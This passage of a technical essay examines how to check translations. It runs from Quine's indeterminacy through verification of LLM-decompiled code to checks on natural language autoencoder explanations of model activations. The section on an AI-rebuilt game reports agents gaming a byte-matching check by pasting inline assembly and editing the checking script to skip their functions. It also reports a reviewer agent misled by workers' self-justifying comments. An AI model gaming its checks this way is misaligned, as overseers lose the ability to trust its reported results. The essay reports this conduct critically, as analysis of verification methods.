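where n is the number of things in the target language, d the average number of facts about each, and α now measures how far the two networks agree. This term does not shrink as the learner receives more text, because two things with matching patterns of facts remain interchangeable. It does shrink as the language describes more relations between things, which is why a complex language may be easier to translate than a simple one.

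### Quine's rival translations

In *Word and Object*, the American philosopher Quine (1960) argued that some ambiguities would remain even with all possible evidence about how people speak. He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that it means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations and noting when people agree.

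The answers would be the same if "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", since such a part is present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist could point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the phrase translated as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same animal as", and then a "yes" fits both translations of "gavagai". Changing the translation of one phrase can compensate for a change in another, much as a return translator can undo a swap of "lender" and "borrower".

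Quine concluded that complete translation manuals could contradict each other and still fit everything that speakers say or would say. If a translation goes beyond the available evidence, the absence of trouble does not support it, because, in Quine's words, "mishap is impossible". *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) separates the claim that contradictory manuals could fit equally well from a second, more striking claim, that there is no fact about which manual is right. The first claim alone shows why consistency cannot prove a translation correct.

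Translators still have to choose, and Quine's student Donald Davidson proposed that they follow the principle of charity, which is to assume that a speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world. Lander University calls these two assumptions coherence and factual correspondence. Quine similarly held that a translation is probably bad if it attributes obviously false beliefs to people.

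Consistency probes assume that the source is consistent, since a contradiction in the translation is evidence of a translator's error only if the source probably did not contain it. This assumption is usually sensible for a manual or a contract, but it is riskier for testimony, because witnesses lie, misremember and contradict themselves. A translator that assumes too readily that a witness is consistent will remove contradictions that the court needs to hear.

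### Replies to Quine

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out the main objections. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed the idea that better questions could show whether a word means "rabbit" or "rabbit part". Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a determined translator could always adjust the rest of the translation manual to fit, though the result might be unnatural.

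Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never completely settles a scientific theory either, but nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that translation is different, because even a complete theory of nature would not settle which translation manual to choose. John Searle and others replied that speakers know what they mean by their own words, so any theory that implies otherwise must be wrong. For example, the woman who said "mi jefe" presumably knew whether she meant her father or her employer.

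Dolan (1967) replied that if people who learn a language end up translating it alike, they are probably using evidence that Quine's criteria leave out. Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, treats indeterminacy as a matter of degree and thinks the degree is probably not very high. Quine did not produce a real pair of rival translation manuals because, he said, that would mean translating an entire language a second time from scratch. His argument therefore shows that consistency does not prove a translation correct, but it does not show that consistent and seriously wrong translations are common. The evidence for that comes from cases such as GPT-4's account of the Sarna religion, which the model produced without any elaborate manual.

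### When the source can be run or questioned

Quine also acknowledged that the more directly a sentence is tied to what people can observe, the less its translations can diverge. His argument is therefore much weaker for a compiled program, because anyone can run the binary. If two decompiled versions behave differently on some input, running the binary on that input shows which versions are wrong. Two versions that always agree may still share an error, but a version that behaves like the binary on every input is correct by the definition in the first section. Finding an input that reveals an error is difficult, and running the program does not show whether names and comments describe its purpose accurately.

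With other sources, a checker can intervene to some extent. A mathematician can test what follows from a Lean definition, and a researcher can alter a model's activations and see how its output changes. An official can ask an asylum seeker whether the man she fled had raised her or employed her.

Researchers disagree about how much they need to intervene with animals to translate their communication. Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi of Tel Aviv University argue that controlled experiments measuring the animals' responses are necessary, according to Ynetnews' *Talking to animals as people fantasize*. Paradise and colleagues reply that such experiments can do harm, since sperm whales have broken off foraging dives on hearing killer whale calls. They also calculate that observation may be enough while translators are still poor. If an observation costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, then under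 their assumptions a translator learned from observation on a quarter of the budget would have an error at most about 0.05 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one learned from experiments. They accept that experiments could still be valuable for fine distinctions and for situations that do not arise naturally.

Quine's problem is hardest to avoid in an archive whose writers are dead. An investigator can check some details by looking for a payment in a bank's ledger or visiting a house that a letter describes. But if the writer is worried in one translation and annoyed in another, there may be no evidence outside the letter to show which is right.

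## Checking decompiled programs

Anyone can run a compiled program, so someone who has a decompiled version can compile it, run it and the original binary on the same input, and compare what the two do. Several checks use this idea, and they differ widely in how many wrong translations they let through.

### What compilation discards

Suppose a game contains the line `if (player->health < 10)`, which tests whether a player's health is below 10. The compiler lays out each player's data in one block of memory, with health perhaps 40 bytes from the start. The compiled instructions only fetch the four bytes at that position and compare them with 10. The words "player" and "health" disappear, along with any comment explaining why 10 matters and much of the information about types, such as whether four bytes hold a whole number, a fraction or a memory address.

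Rule-based decompilers such as Ghidra and the commercial Hex-Rays recover what they can from the instructions and print placeholders for the rest. For the health figure, Hex-Rays might print `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)`, meaning the four bytes that start 40 bytes after the address a1, the function's first argument. `_DWORD` means that the type of those bytes is unknown. The code is hard to read, but the reader can see which parts the tool could not identify.

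A language model usually replaces the placeholder with a guessed name. If the right name is `player->health` and the model writes `player->ammo`, the code can still compile to the same instructions, but a reader will think the game is checking ammunition. If the model also gets the layout of the block wrong, the name may refer to a different four bytes, and the program will behave differently.

*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, a September 2026 paper by Chang Liu, Edward Raff and Kristopher Micinski, measured how often eight systems replace visible gaps with inventions. Some, called refinement models, rewrite the output of a rule-based decompiler, while end-to-end models work directly from assembly. All but one of the refinement models removed 40–98% of the placeholders. When Ghidra's output failed to compile, a leftover placeholder appeared in the error message 43%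 of the time. For most of the language models, something the model had introduced appeared in the error message 42–72% of the time.

When the researchers inspected 60 outputs by hand, only 12% of the introduced names referred to nothing in the original. The rest were new names or replacements for something real, most often a standard library function in place of the project's own version. Such a substitution is easy to overlook, and it can change the program's behaviour if the project's version did something extra.

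Rule-based tools make silent mistakes too. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that takes five whole numbers and reports the first one that is not above zero. Angr, a rule-based decompiler, produced a tidy chain of conditions but declared the five numbers as unsigned, a type that has no negative values. The bits that stand for −3 in a signed number stand for 4,294,967,293 in an unsigned one, so angr's version treats −3 as positive and does not report it. Ghidra's version was much uglier, with an assignment inside a condition, but it gave the right answers.

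### Compiling is a weak check

As the first section noted, compiling shows only that code is well formed, for example that it uses no undefined names. Liu, Raff and Micinski tested how much a successful compilation is worth on 291 functions from libraries on the code-sharing site GitHub, typically about 23 lines long. They ran each decompiled function that compiled on a large set of inputs and counted it as matching only if it behaved like the original on all of them:

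| Decompiler | Functions that compiled | Functions that matched | Compiled functions that behaved differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% | 1–2% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% | about 4% |
| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% | 31% |
| GLM-5.2, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 80% | 71% | 10% |
| GLM-5.2, working from assembly | 41% | 28% | about 32% |

LLM4Decompile, a model built for decompilation, raised the share of functions that compiled from 75% with Ghidra to 90%, but lowered the share that matched from 74% to 62%. It repaired 42 functions that had not matched in Ghidra's version, but another 77 matched only in Ghidra's. Someone who accepted every function that compiled would have been wrong about almost none of Ghidra's and nearly a third of LLM4Decompile's.

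Part of the reason is that placeholders often stop Ghidra's output from compiling, so gaps that might have caused errors are caught at the build. A model that fills every gap removes that warning. DeGPT-Qwen, the refinement model that changed the least, removed only 16% of the placeholders. Its output compiled 74% of the time, slightly less often than Ghidra's, and 69% of its functions matched.

Compilation is an even weaker check when the translator can keep revising its code until it compiles. CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification Fails?* (2026) summarises an April 2026 preprint in which methods that used only compiler feedback got 99–100% of functions to compile, but only 32–42% to run correctly. Adding feedback from running the code raised the share that ran correctly to 43–50%.

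### Passing a fixed set of tests

A fixed test pairs an input with the output that the original gives for it. Several benchmarks for comparing decompilers include such tests. Across three of them, 12,133 decompiled functions passed every test supplied. Liu, Raff and Micinski found that 4.9% of these functions still behaved differently from the original on other inputs. The highest rate for one system on one benchmark was 13%. Of all the functions that behaved differently, 77% produced a wrong result without crashing.

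The published totals also let us estimate how often wrong translations pass the supplied tests. Of 15,379 functions run on both the supplied tests and the wider set of inputs, about 24% diverged from the original on the wider set, and about one in six of those had passed every supplied test. A pass therefore raised the chance that a function was right from about 76% to 95%. The one-in-six figure is an average, and the share of the divergence that the supplied tests missed ranged from 3% to 45%.

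The function decode6, from the ExeBench benchmark, shows how a fault can escape detection. It converts a position number, v, into a column x and a row y on a grid. The grid consists of vertical bands six columns wide, except that the last band takes whatever columns are left over. The numbering starts in the bottom row of the first band, fills that band row by row, and then moves to the next.

On a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, the first two bands have 48 positions each, so they contain positions 0 to 95, and the last band is 4 columns wide. Counting from 0, position 100 is number 4 in the last band. Numbers 0 to 3 fill its bottom row, row 7, so number 4 is at the start of row 6. The right answer for position 100 is column 12, row 6.

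The original code uses the constant 6 for the ordinary band width and a variable, D, for the width of the band that contains the position. The version produced by SK2Decompile, another refinement model, uses a single variable, r, for both. It starts at 6 and changes to 4 when the position falls in the last band. Later steps that still need the 6 then use 4 instead. The divisions below drop any remainder:

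| Step | Original | SK2Decompile's version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ordinary bands | (16 − 4) / 6 = 2 | (16 − 4) / 6 = 2 |
| Band containing position 100 | 100 / (6 × 8) = 2, the last band | 100 / (6 × 8) = 2, the last band |
| Width of the last band | D = 16 − 6 × 2 = 4 | r = 16 − 6 × 2 = 4 |
| Positions in the earlier bands | 6 × 8 × 2 = 96 | 4 × 8 × 2 = 64 |
| Position within the last band | 100 − 96 = 4 | 100 − 64 = 36 |
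| Column, x | 6 × 2 + remainder of 4 / 4 = 12 | 4 × 2 + remainder of 36 / 4 = 8 |
| Row, y | 8 − 1 − 4 / 4 = 6 | 8 − 1 − 36 / 4 = −2 |

SK2Decompile's version returns (8, −2), but the grid has no row −2. It still passed all ten tests supplied with decode6 because none of them used a position in the last band, so r stayed at 6 and both versions did the same arithmetic. On 100 inputs generated by a program, it agreed with the original on only 70.

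LLM4Decompile's version also passed all ten tests but failed for a different reason. To check whether a position is in the last band, the original divides v by 6 × height and compares the result with the number of ordinary bands. LLM4Decompile's version multiplies the number of bands by height × 6 and compares the product with v, which is equivalent in ordinary arithmetic. But the computer stores these values as 64-bit numbers, which cannot exceed about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. On a grid 10 billion columns wide and 1 billion rows high, the product is about 10¹⁹, so it overflows and becomes negative, and the function places position 0 in the last band.

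The second fault is harmless for grids of any normal size, though it could matter if an attacker can choose the dimensions. SK2Decompile's fault would show up in everyday use. Both versions count as divergent in the figures above, which therefore include some faults that a particular user could tolerate. The output from Ghidra and Hex-Rays kept the original operations and matched on all 100 generated inputs.

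### Fuzzing

Fuzzing replaces hand-picked tests with a large number of generated inputs. A fuzzer runs a program, makes small changes to its input, and keeps any change that reaches a part of the code that earlier inputs missed. This makes it good at finding rarely used branches such as the last band in decode6. Liu, Raff and Micinski built their check, Decompile-Diverge, around a fuzzer:

1. Write a driver, a small program that turns raw bytes into arguments for the function. The system does this automatically for most functions.
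2. Fuzz the original function for up to ten minutes and save the inputs.
3. Run the decompiled version on the same inputs.
4. Compare the two versions' return values, the data they wrote to memory and their global variables, and note any crash or endless loop.

The original program provides the correct answers, so nobody has to supply them. To avoid false alarms on the GitHub functions, a difference counted only if it reappeared in four further runs.

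A match is still not proof. The generated inputs reached 90% of the lines and 82% of the branches in the average GitHub function, so the comparison would have missed any fault in the remaining branches. It also left out some parts of memory whose layout can change for harmless reasons. The true share of matching functions can therefore only be lower than the measured share. The rule of three does not apply either, because the fuzzer does not choose its inputs at random.

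The researchers had the original source code, so they knew what arguments each function takes. Someone who has only the binary must first work out the arguments from its instructions, or else fuzz the whole program through its ordinary inputs. With malware, all of this has to happen on an isolated machine.

### Vulnerabilities that disappear

People often decompile a program to look for security flaws, so a translation that silently removes a flaw is particularly harmful. Liu, Raff and Micinski collected 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 94 projects, along with inputs that made each one crash. LLM4Decompile's output compiled for 183 of them. In 25 of these, or 8.7% of all 287, the input that crashed the original did not crash the decompiled version.

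A flaw of this kind may depend on a detail such as the size of a number or a missing check on the length of a text. If the model writes a larger type, or adds the check a careful programmer would have included, the flaw disappears from the translation but remains in the program people run. An auditor reading the translation would then miss it. The crash disappeared in none of the 85 functions that compiled from Ghidra's output, in 3 from Hex-Rays, and in 11 of 66 from GLM-5.2, which worked from assembly.

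Testers should therefore count it as a failure when the original program crashes on an input and the recompiled version does not. Someone used to testing new software may instead count a version that never crashes as the better one. An auditor who already knows of a flaw that crashes the program can quickly check the decompiler by confirming that the recompiled code still crashes on the same input.

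### Larger programs and newer models

Most of the systems in these experiments are small models trained specifically for decompilation, and they translated one function at a time. *SCDBench* (Qin, Song and Gervais, 2026) tested three general-purpose models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5) on complete smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer digital money. More than 99% of the contracts on Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, are public only in compiled form, so people who entrust money to one usually cannot read it.

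The benchmark uses 600 contracts whose source code is known and replays 227,383 recorded test cases on the decompiled versions. A function passes only if it returns the same data, fails on the same inputs, writes the same log entries and makes the same changes to stored data. The best model got 42 contracts (7%) entirely right. This standard is demanding because the contracts have about 24 public functions on average. A translator that got 90% of functions right, with independent errors, would get all 24 right only 8% of the time. But one wrong function may be enough to lose the money. Giving a model one chance to fix its compilation errors improved the results substantially.

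In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, Liu, Huang and colleagues ran five established decompilers on 640 binaries and had language models repair the output until it compiled, for up to 50 rounds. With the best combination of decompiler and model, 22.3% of programs behaved at least partly like the original, about 50 percentage points below the share that compiled. Only 1.2% printed exactly the same output. The choice of decompiler changed the results by a factor of 20, and the choice of repair model by a factor of 1.6. A repair model can make code compile, but without the binary it cannot recover information the decompiler lost.

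Newer models are much better at this kind of work. According to Popular AI's *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges in SRE-Bench, a benchmark built from private programs, at the first attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%. These figures don't give an error rate for decompilation, because solving a challenge about a binary is different from translating all of it correctly. But they suggest that a translation from one of the newest models is more likely to be right, before any checking, than the tables above imply. The checks still have the same weaknesses, because a test that never reaches the last band will miss a fault there whichever model wrote the code.

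### Proving equivalence with a solver

A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions or proves that none exist, can check all inputs at once. A checking tool first runs both versions of a function on symbols such as v and "width" instead of numbers, which gives a formula for each output. The solver then searches for an input on which the formulas differ. For SK2Decompile's version of decode6, one such input is (100, 16, 8). If the solver proves that no such input exists, the two versions give the same output for every input.

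Liu, Raff and Micinski mention one tool of this kind, D-Helix, which was designed to test rule-based decompilers and compares the original binary with the recompiled one. The method works best on short functions without complicated loops. If a loop can run any number of times, the tool usually checks only a limited number of repetitions, and the proof covers only those. The tool also needs a model of everything the function uses, including memory and calls to the operating system. On long functions, the solver may run out of time before giving an answer.

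The formulas also have to use 64-bit arithmetic, as the processor does, or the proof can miss errors. If a tool treated the numbers in decode6 as integers of unlimited size, the solver would correctly prove that multiplying gives the same answer as dividing for any real grid, and LLM4Decompile's overflow would go undetected.

### Recompiling to identical bytes

The strictest check is to compile the translation and compare the result with the original binary byte by byte. If the instructions and the data they refer to are identical, the two programs do the same thing on every input, so nobody has to run them to check. This is an unusually strong form of back-translation. It assumes that nobody has tampered with the compiler, which diverse double-compiling can check.

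Hobbyists who rebuild old video games call this matching decompilation. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that it requires the original compiler and settings, because another compiler version may produce different instructions from the same code. A binary often contains traces of the compiler that made it, but an old or customised compiler may no longer be available.

Even with the right compiler, many correct translations fail to reproduce the original bytes. Swapping two lines that do not affect each other can change which processor register holds a value, and so change the bytes. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an error. In the first section's terms, the pass rate is close to zero for wrong translations, but also for correct ones until somebody adjusts the code to match. *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* (Lewis, 2026) reports that understanding what a function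 did was generally not the difficult part.

AI has greatly reduced the work. Chris Lewis and several volunteers used it to match every function of the game *Snowboard Kids* in 84 days, compared with 596 days for the sequel, which they had worked on first. Lewis's earlier article, *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, described work on the sequel as stuck at about 75%, perhaps permanently. Part of the speedup came from experience, and experts still had to help with about 4.8% of the changes that produced a match. Results also vary between games. gambiconf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* reports that an AI system matched 74% of the functions in a benchmark, but the same approach reached 51% of a 2001 Game Boy Advance game with unusually long functions.

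Some mismatches come from addresses. An instruction that calls another function contains that function's location, which can change whenever another part of the program changes length. Careful checkers handle these references separately and confirm that each one still points to the same thing.

### A game rebuilt by AI agents

A game decompilation project that Heumann described in October 2026 clearly showed the difference between code that looks right and code that matches. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, released in 2009. In the first month, three AI agents decompiled functions and a fourth reviewed their work. They translated about 80% of the game. It started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the code was very readable, so the team believed the work was going well.

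In fact, much of the code was wrong. Besides the invented and missing logic mentioned in the first section, the agents had given functions the wrong arguments and laid out data incorrectly. They had also redesigned parts of the program. For example, the original read its settings directly from memory, but the agents had put them in a table, where looking them up took orders of magnitude longer.

The reviewing agent caught some bugs but let these changes through. Heumann gives two reasons. First, nobody had defined "correct", and because the team also wanted a more modern and portable game, the reviewer could treat departures from the original as improvements. Second, the workers had written comments justifying their changes, and the reviewer accepted these without checking them against the binary. Heumann compares this to prompt injection, in which text that a model is supposed to examine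 ends up directing the model. The reviewer could read the source, so this was nominally a spot check, but its verdicts depended largely on the workers' explanations.

The team then postponed the modernisation and built an automatic check that passed or failed each function. According to CodeReport Global, the check compiled the function with the original tools, compared the bytes, and confirmed that references pointed to the same places. Some agents tried to get round the check by using inline assembly, which means writing processor instructions directly into the C++ code. Copying the original instructions this way produces identical bytes but translates nothing. Agents also tried to edit the checking script so that it would skip their functions. The team moved the check to a separate automated system and added a test to detect changes to the script.

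After three months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware. Fuzzing and human review would be most useful for the 16% that were present but didn't match, since these may or may not behave correctly. Heumann also reported that the game was fully playable, but this is weaker evidence than the byte-for-byte matches, because the faulty version from the first month had also started and loaded maps.

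### When the code changes after it has matched

Many people want decompiled code so that they can improve it, but even a harmless improvement usually changes the bytes, so they need another way to compare behaviour. *AI přepracovala 300 tisíc řádků Street Fighteru III* (Dolejš, 2026) describes how AI agents spent three weeks reworking the decompiled code of a fighting game until it had the highest possible score on a measure of code quality. To check the new code, the developers replayed recorded matches and compared a hash of the game's state after every frame. A hash is a short number calculated from a larger body of data, and it almost always changes if the data changes.

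This is stricter than most fixed tests because a small error in a fighter's position shows up in the frame where it happens, even if the match ends the same way. But Dolejš points out that the method catches only errors in data that enters the hash. If the hash left out sound, for instance, a wrong sound effect would pass. The method also misses faults in situations the recordings don't include, such as a move that nobody used.

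### Names, comments and stated purpose

Even identical bytes are no evidence that names and comments are accurate, as the false comment "saves a backup" showed earlier. This hardly matters to someone who wants to run the program, but the names may be the most important part of the translation for someone who wants to know what it does.

Hobbyists know that decompiled code must do more than produce the right bytes. Simon Willison, who writes about AI tools, quotes Lewis's requirement that matching code also look like something a programmer of the period would plausibly have written. This rules out tricks such as copied instructions, but because the requirement concerns style, code that meets it can still contain plausible names that are false.

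Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) give some evidence of how such names affect readers. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, they watched 24 novices and 24 experts analyse two binaries, one with a language model's help and one without. The model could summarise functions, suggest names and point out possible vulnerabilities. With its help, the novices' rate of understanding rose by about 98%, to the level of the experts. The experts gained almost nothing, and false claims about vulnerabilities set some of them back.

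Participants who had the model's help recovered at least 66% more names, comments and types, but most of those from the model were unhelpful. The model was most useful for well-known algorithms, which participants recognised up to 2.4 times as fast, and least useful for large or unfamiliar functions, where a reader most needs accurate names. The study took place in 2024 and 2025, so today's models would probably do better. It also covered only reading, and participants could not run the programs to check the model's output.

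Running the program is often the best way to test a name. A debugger, a tool that pauses a program and shows its memory, lets an investigator watch the four bytes labelled "health" while a player takes damage. If the value falls with each hit, the name is probably right. The investigator can also set the value to 5 and see whether the health bar on the screen drops. Names that refer to nothing visible are harder to test, but they should at least fit every place where the program uses the value. If a variable called "retry_count" also determines how much memory to reserve, the name is probably wrong. Investigators should also test comments about what a function is for, for example by running a routine described as saving a backup and looking for the backup file.

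## Checking plain-language explanations of neural activations

Someone who doubts a name in a decompiled program can run the code around it, but an English explanation of an activation has no code to run. Most of the useful checks depend on the text the model was processing, which the person relying on the explanation usually has, or on the model, which they can often access.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

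Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published the method in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a translator and a return translator that learn together. The model under study is called the target model, and training works as follows:

1. The target model reads some text. The researchers record its activation, h, at one layer and one token (a word or piece of a word), and scale it to length 1.
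2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives h in a fixed prompt, in a place where a word would normally go. It writes a few short passages of English.
3. The reconstructor, a second copy cut off at the layer that h came from, reads only this English and produces a vector of its own.
4. Training adjusts both copies so that the new vector comes closer to h.

With T for the verbalizer and R for the reconstructor, the loss that training tries to reduce is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

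L = average of ‖h − R(T(h))‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, which makes explanations more likely if they lead to a smaller distance. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the English and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

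Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one stopped. These lists were guesses, since Claude Opus 4.5 never saw the activations. They trained the verbalizer to produce the lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and training the two together raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

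This training does not reward truth, because the loss only compares two vectors. Any English that brings the reconstructor's output close to h will do, including English in which both halves relabel things the same way. In some early runs without the preparatory stage, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this with the preparatory stage and a penalty for drifting from its style, which keep the English readable but don't ensure that it is true.

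In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner tested how much the initial guesses matter. They started one NLA with entirely implausible statements about what the model was thinking. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as NLAs that started with sensible ones, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that an explanation is even plausible.

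### The developers' own checks

To look for private codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the reconstructor altered explanations. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow as training went on. The reconstructor evidently did not rely on exact wording or the order of the points.

They then had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split explanations into claims and judge each one against the text. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether a given claim was true. Deleting a false claim on a related subject also did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that closeness of subject alone would produce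 this pattern. True claims about a text tend to be closest to its subject, so deleting them could do more harm even if the reconstructor does not respond to truth.

The same researchers found that claims about themes, such as "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records", were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred were also more likely to be true. To measure recurrence, they explained each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often a claim in the final token's explanation had appeared in the earlier ones. However, the same verbalizer wrote all ten explanations, so its errors can recur too.

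The most convincing confirmation came from evidence outside the NLA. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply well before it began and hardly mentioned any other languages.

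The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good evidence that the explanations reflected something real, because the training data does not depend on the NLA. It doesn't confirm every sentence in the explanations, such as a statement that the model took the user for a Russian speaker.

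Another way to test an explanation is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the end of that line, the explanations already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and gave both versions to the reconstructor. The difference between the two resulting vectors is

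Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation).

They added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at that point, a technique called steering, and let the model continue. If the model had planned to end on "rabbit", it should now end on "mouse" or "house".

This worked about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, Claude Opus 4.6 kept its original rhyme, although the same method worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA for a different layer. A failed edit is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, though a successful one is good evidence that the state affects the output.

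### What the reconstruction depends on

If the reconstructor gets close to an activation, it must have used something in the English explanation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested which parts it used, in a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims and changed each to a false alternative, leaving the rest of the explanation alone. The change made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims, with a range of 1.6% to 4.2% depending on how large a drop counted.

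The figure is a lower bound, because the test found only 28% of the topics in a control where the activations did encode them. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5%. The result means that a good reconstruction is almost no evidence for any particular detail. It does not mean that 98% of the claims were false, since a claim can be true without the reconstructor using it.

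The score seems to depend mostly on the general subject of the text. Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89% of the score, but blanking out the content words left only 4%. The activation may contain hardly any of the details. Dingeto trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one property from an activation. The probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject. The verbalizer probably fills in the missing details with names and quotations that would be plausible in such a text.

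Anyone repeating the test should check that each edit changes only one claim. One model that Dingeto tried as an editor managed this only 68% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding words too, and these extra changes made the reconstruction appear to depend on about seven times as many claims.

Dingeto also trained small models on invented stories, so the correct answer was known for every activation. Private codes appeared in all five runs of the standard method. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the explanation put her at the market with a mirror. Changing "Mia", which was correct, barely affected the reconstruction. Changing "market" or "mirror" made it clearly worse, so the reconstructor was getting information from the false words. It also relied on a false statement about what Mia did next, although the model had not yet read that part of the story when the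 activation was recorded.

As with the swapped lender and borrower, paraphrasing would probably not have exposed this code, but an independent reconstructor, trained without this verbalizer's output, did. The original reconstructor depended on the coded wording in 53–89% of cases, compared with 8–23% for the independent one. The independent reconstructor still relied on the true claims, so it was not simply worse at using the explanations.

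*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether a released NLA for the same Qwen model can be used to distinguish a true account of an activation from a false one. The reconstructor turned each account into a vector, and the test picked the account whose vector was closer to the real activation. This favoured the NLA, because the reconstructor had been trained with the verbalizer and the test used the real activation, which a human reader has no access to.

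The correct explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of activations from other conversations. It won only 60.2% of comparisons against versions that differed from it in one false claim, where chance is 50%. That figure comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval (47% to 73%) includes chance. In one conversation about trademark compliance, the only difference in the false version was "copyright" in place of "trademark". Changing one claim moved the reconstruction away from the true activation by 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases that kept the meaning moved it by 1.78 degrees.

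Private codes do not seem to explain the result. When an outside model reworded explanations without changing their meaning, this typically did only 2.1% as much damage as substituting an explanation of a different activation. Edits that swapped words mechanically, without necessarily making a claim false, did better and worse than the originals about equally often, so the 60.2% may reflect a weak sensitivity to meaning.

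Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's original explanation was true and didn't check its claims, which probably makes the NLA look worse than it is. If the verbalizer had already got a detail wrong, the comparison was between two false claims, and there was no reason to expect either to give a better reconstruction. The next study suggests that such errors were common.

### How many claims the text supports

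Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model split explanations into claims and compare each with the text that the target model had read. They tested four released NLAs, three that they trained themselves by the original method, and three trained by a new method called Flow-NLA. The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support:

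| Target model | Released NLA | Retrained by the original method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | not tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | not tested | not tested |

Some unsupported claims may correctly describe what the model expected to come next, so the share of false claims could be lower than the share of unsupported ones. But many were made up. In one text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then the surname as Scott Gellell, and then the full name as Tracy Ellzell. A reader without the text could have seen from the contradictions that something was wrong, but not that all three names were wrong.

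The same explanations contained a lot of real information. Given only the explanation from a released NLA, a language model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. So an explanation can be a good guide to what a text is about even though most of its individual claims are unsupported.

The reconstructor can add little as a check on a single claim. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being right, roughly the share that Lek and colleagues found supported, and that it passes if it beats a rival in Denamganaï's comparison. Right claims would pass about 60% of the time and wrong ones at least 40%, or more often if the rival was wrong too. By the formula in the first section, a pass would raise the chance that the claim is right from 20% to 27% at best.

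More training by the original method does not seem to reduce confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In the three NLAs that Lek and colleagues retrained, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and judges, which may explain why their results differ.

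### Training better translators

Flow-NLA changes what counts as a useful explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the explanation narrows this to north or south. The original method requires a single best guess from the reconstructor. That guess is the average of north and south, which is zero, so the reconstructor does no better than it would with no explanation, and the verbalizer gets no credit for ruling out half the possibilities.

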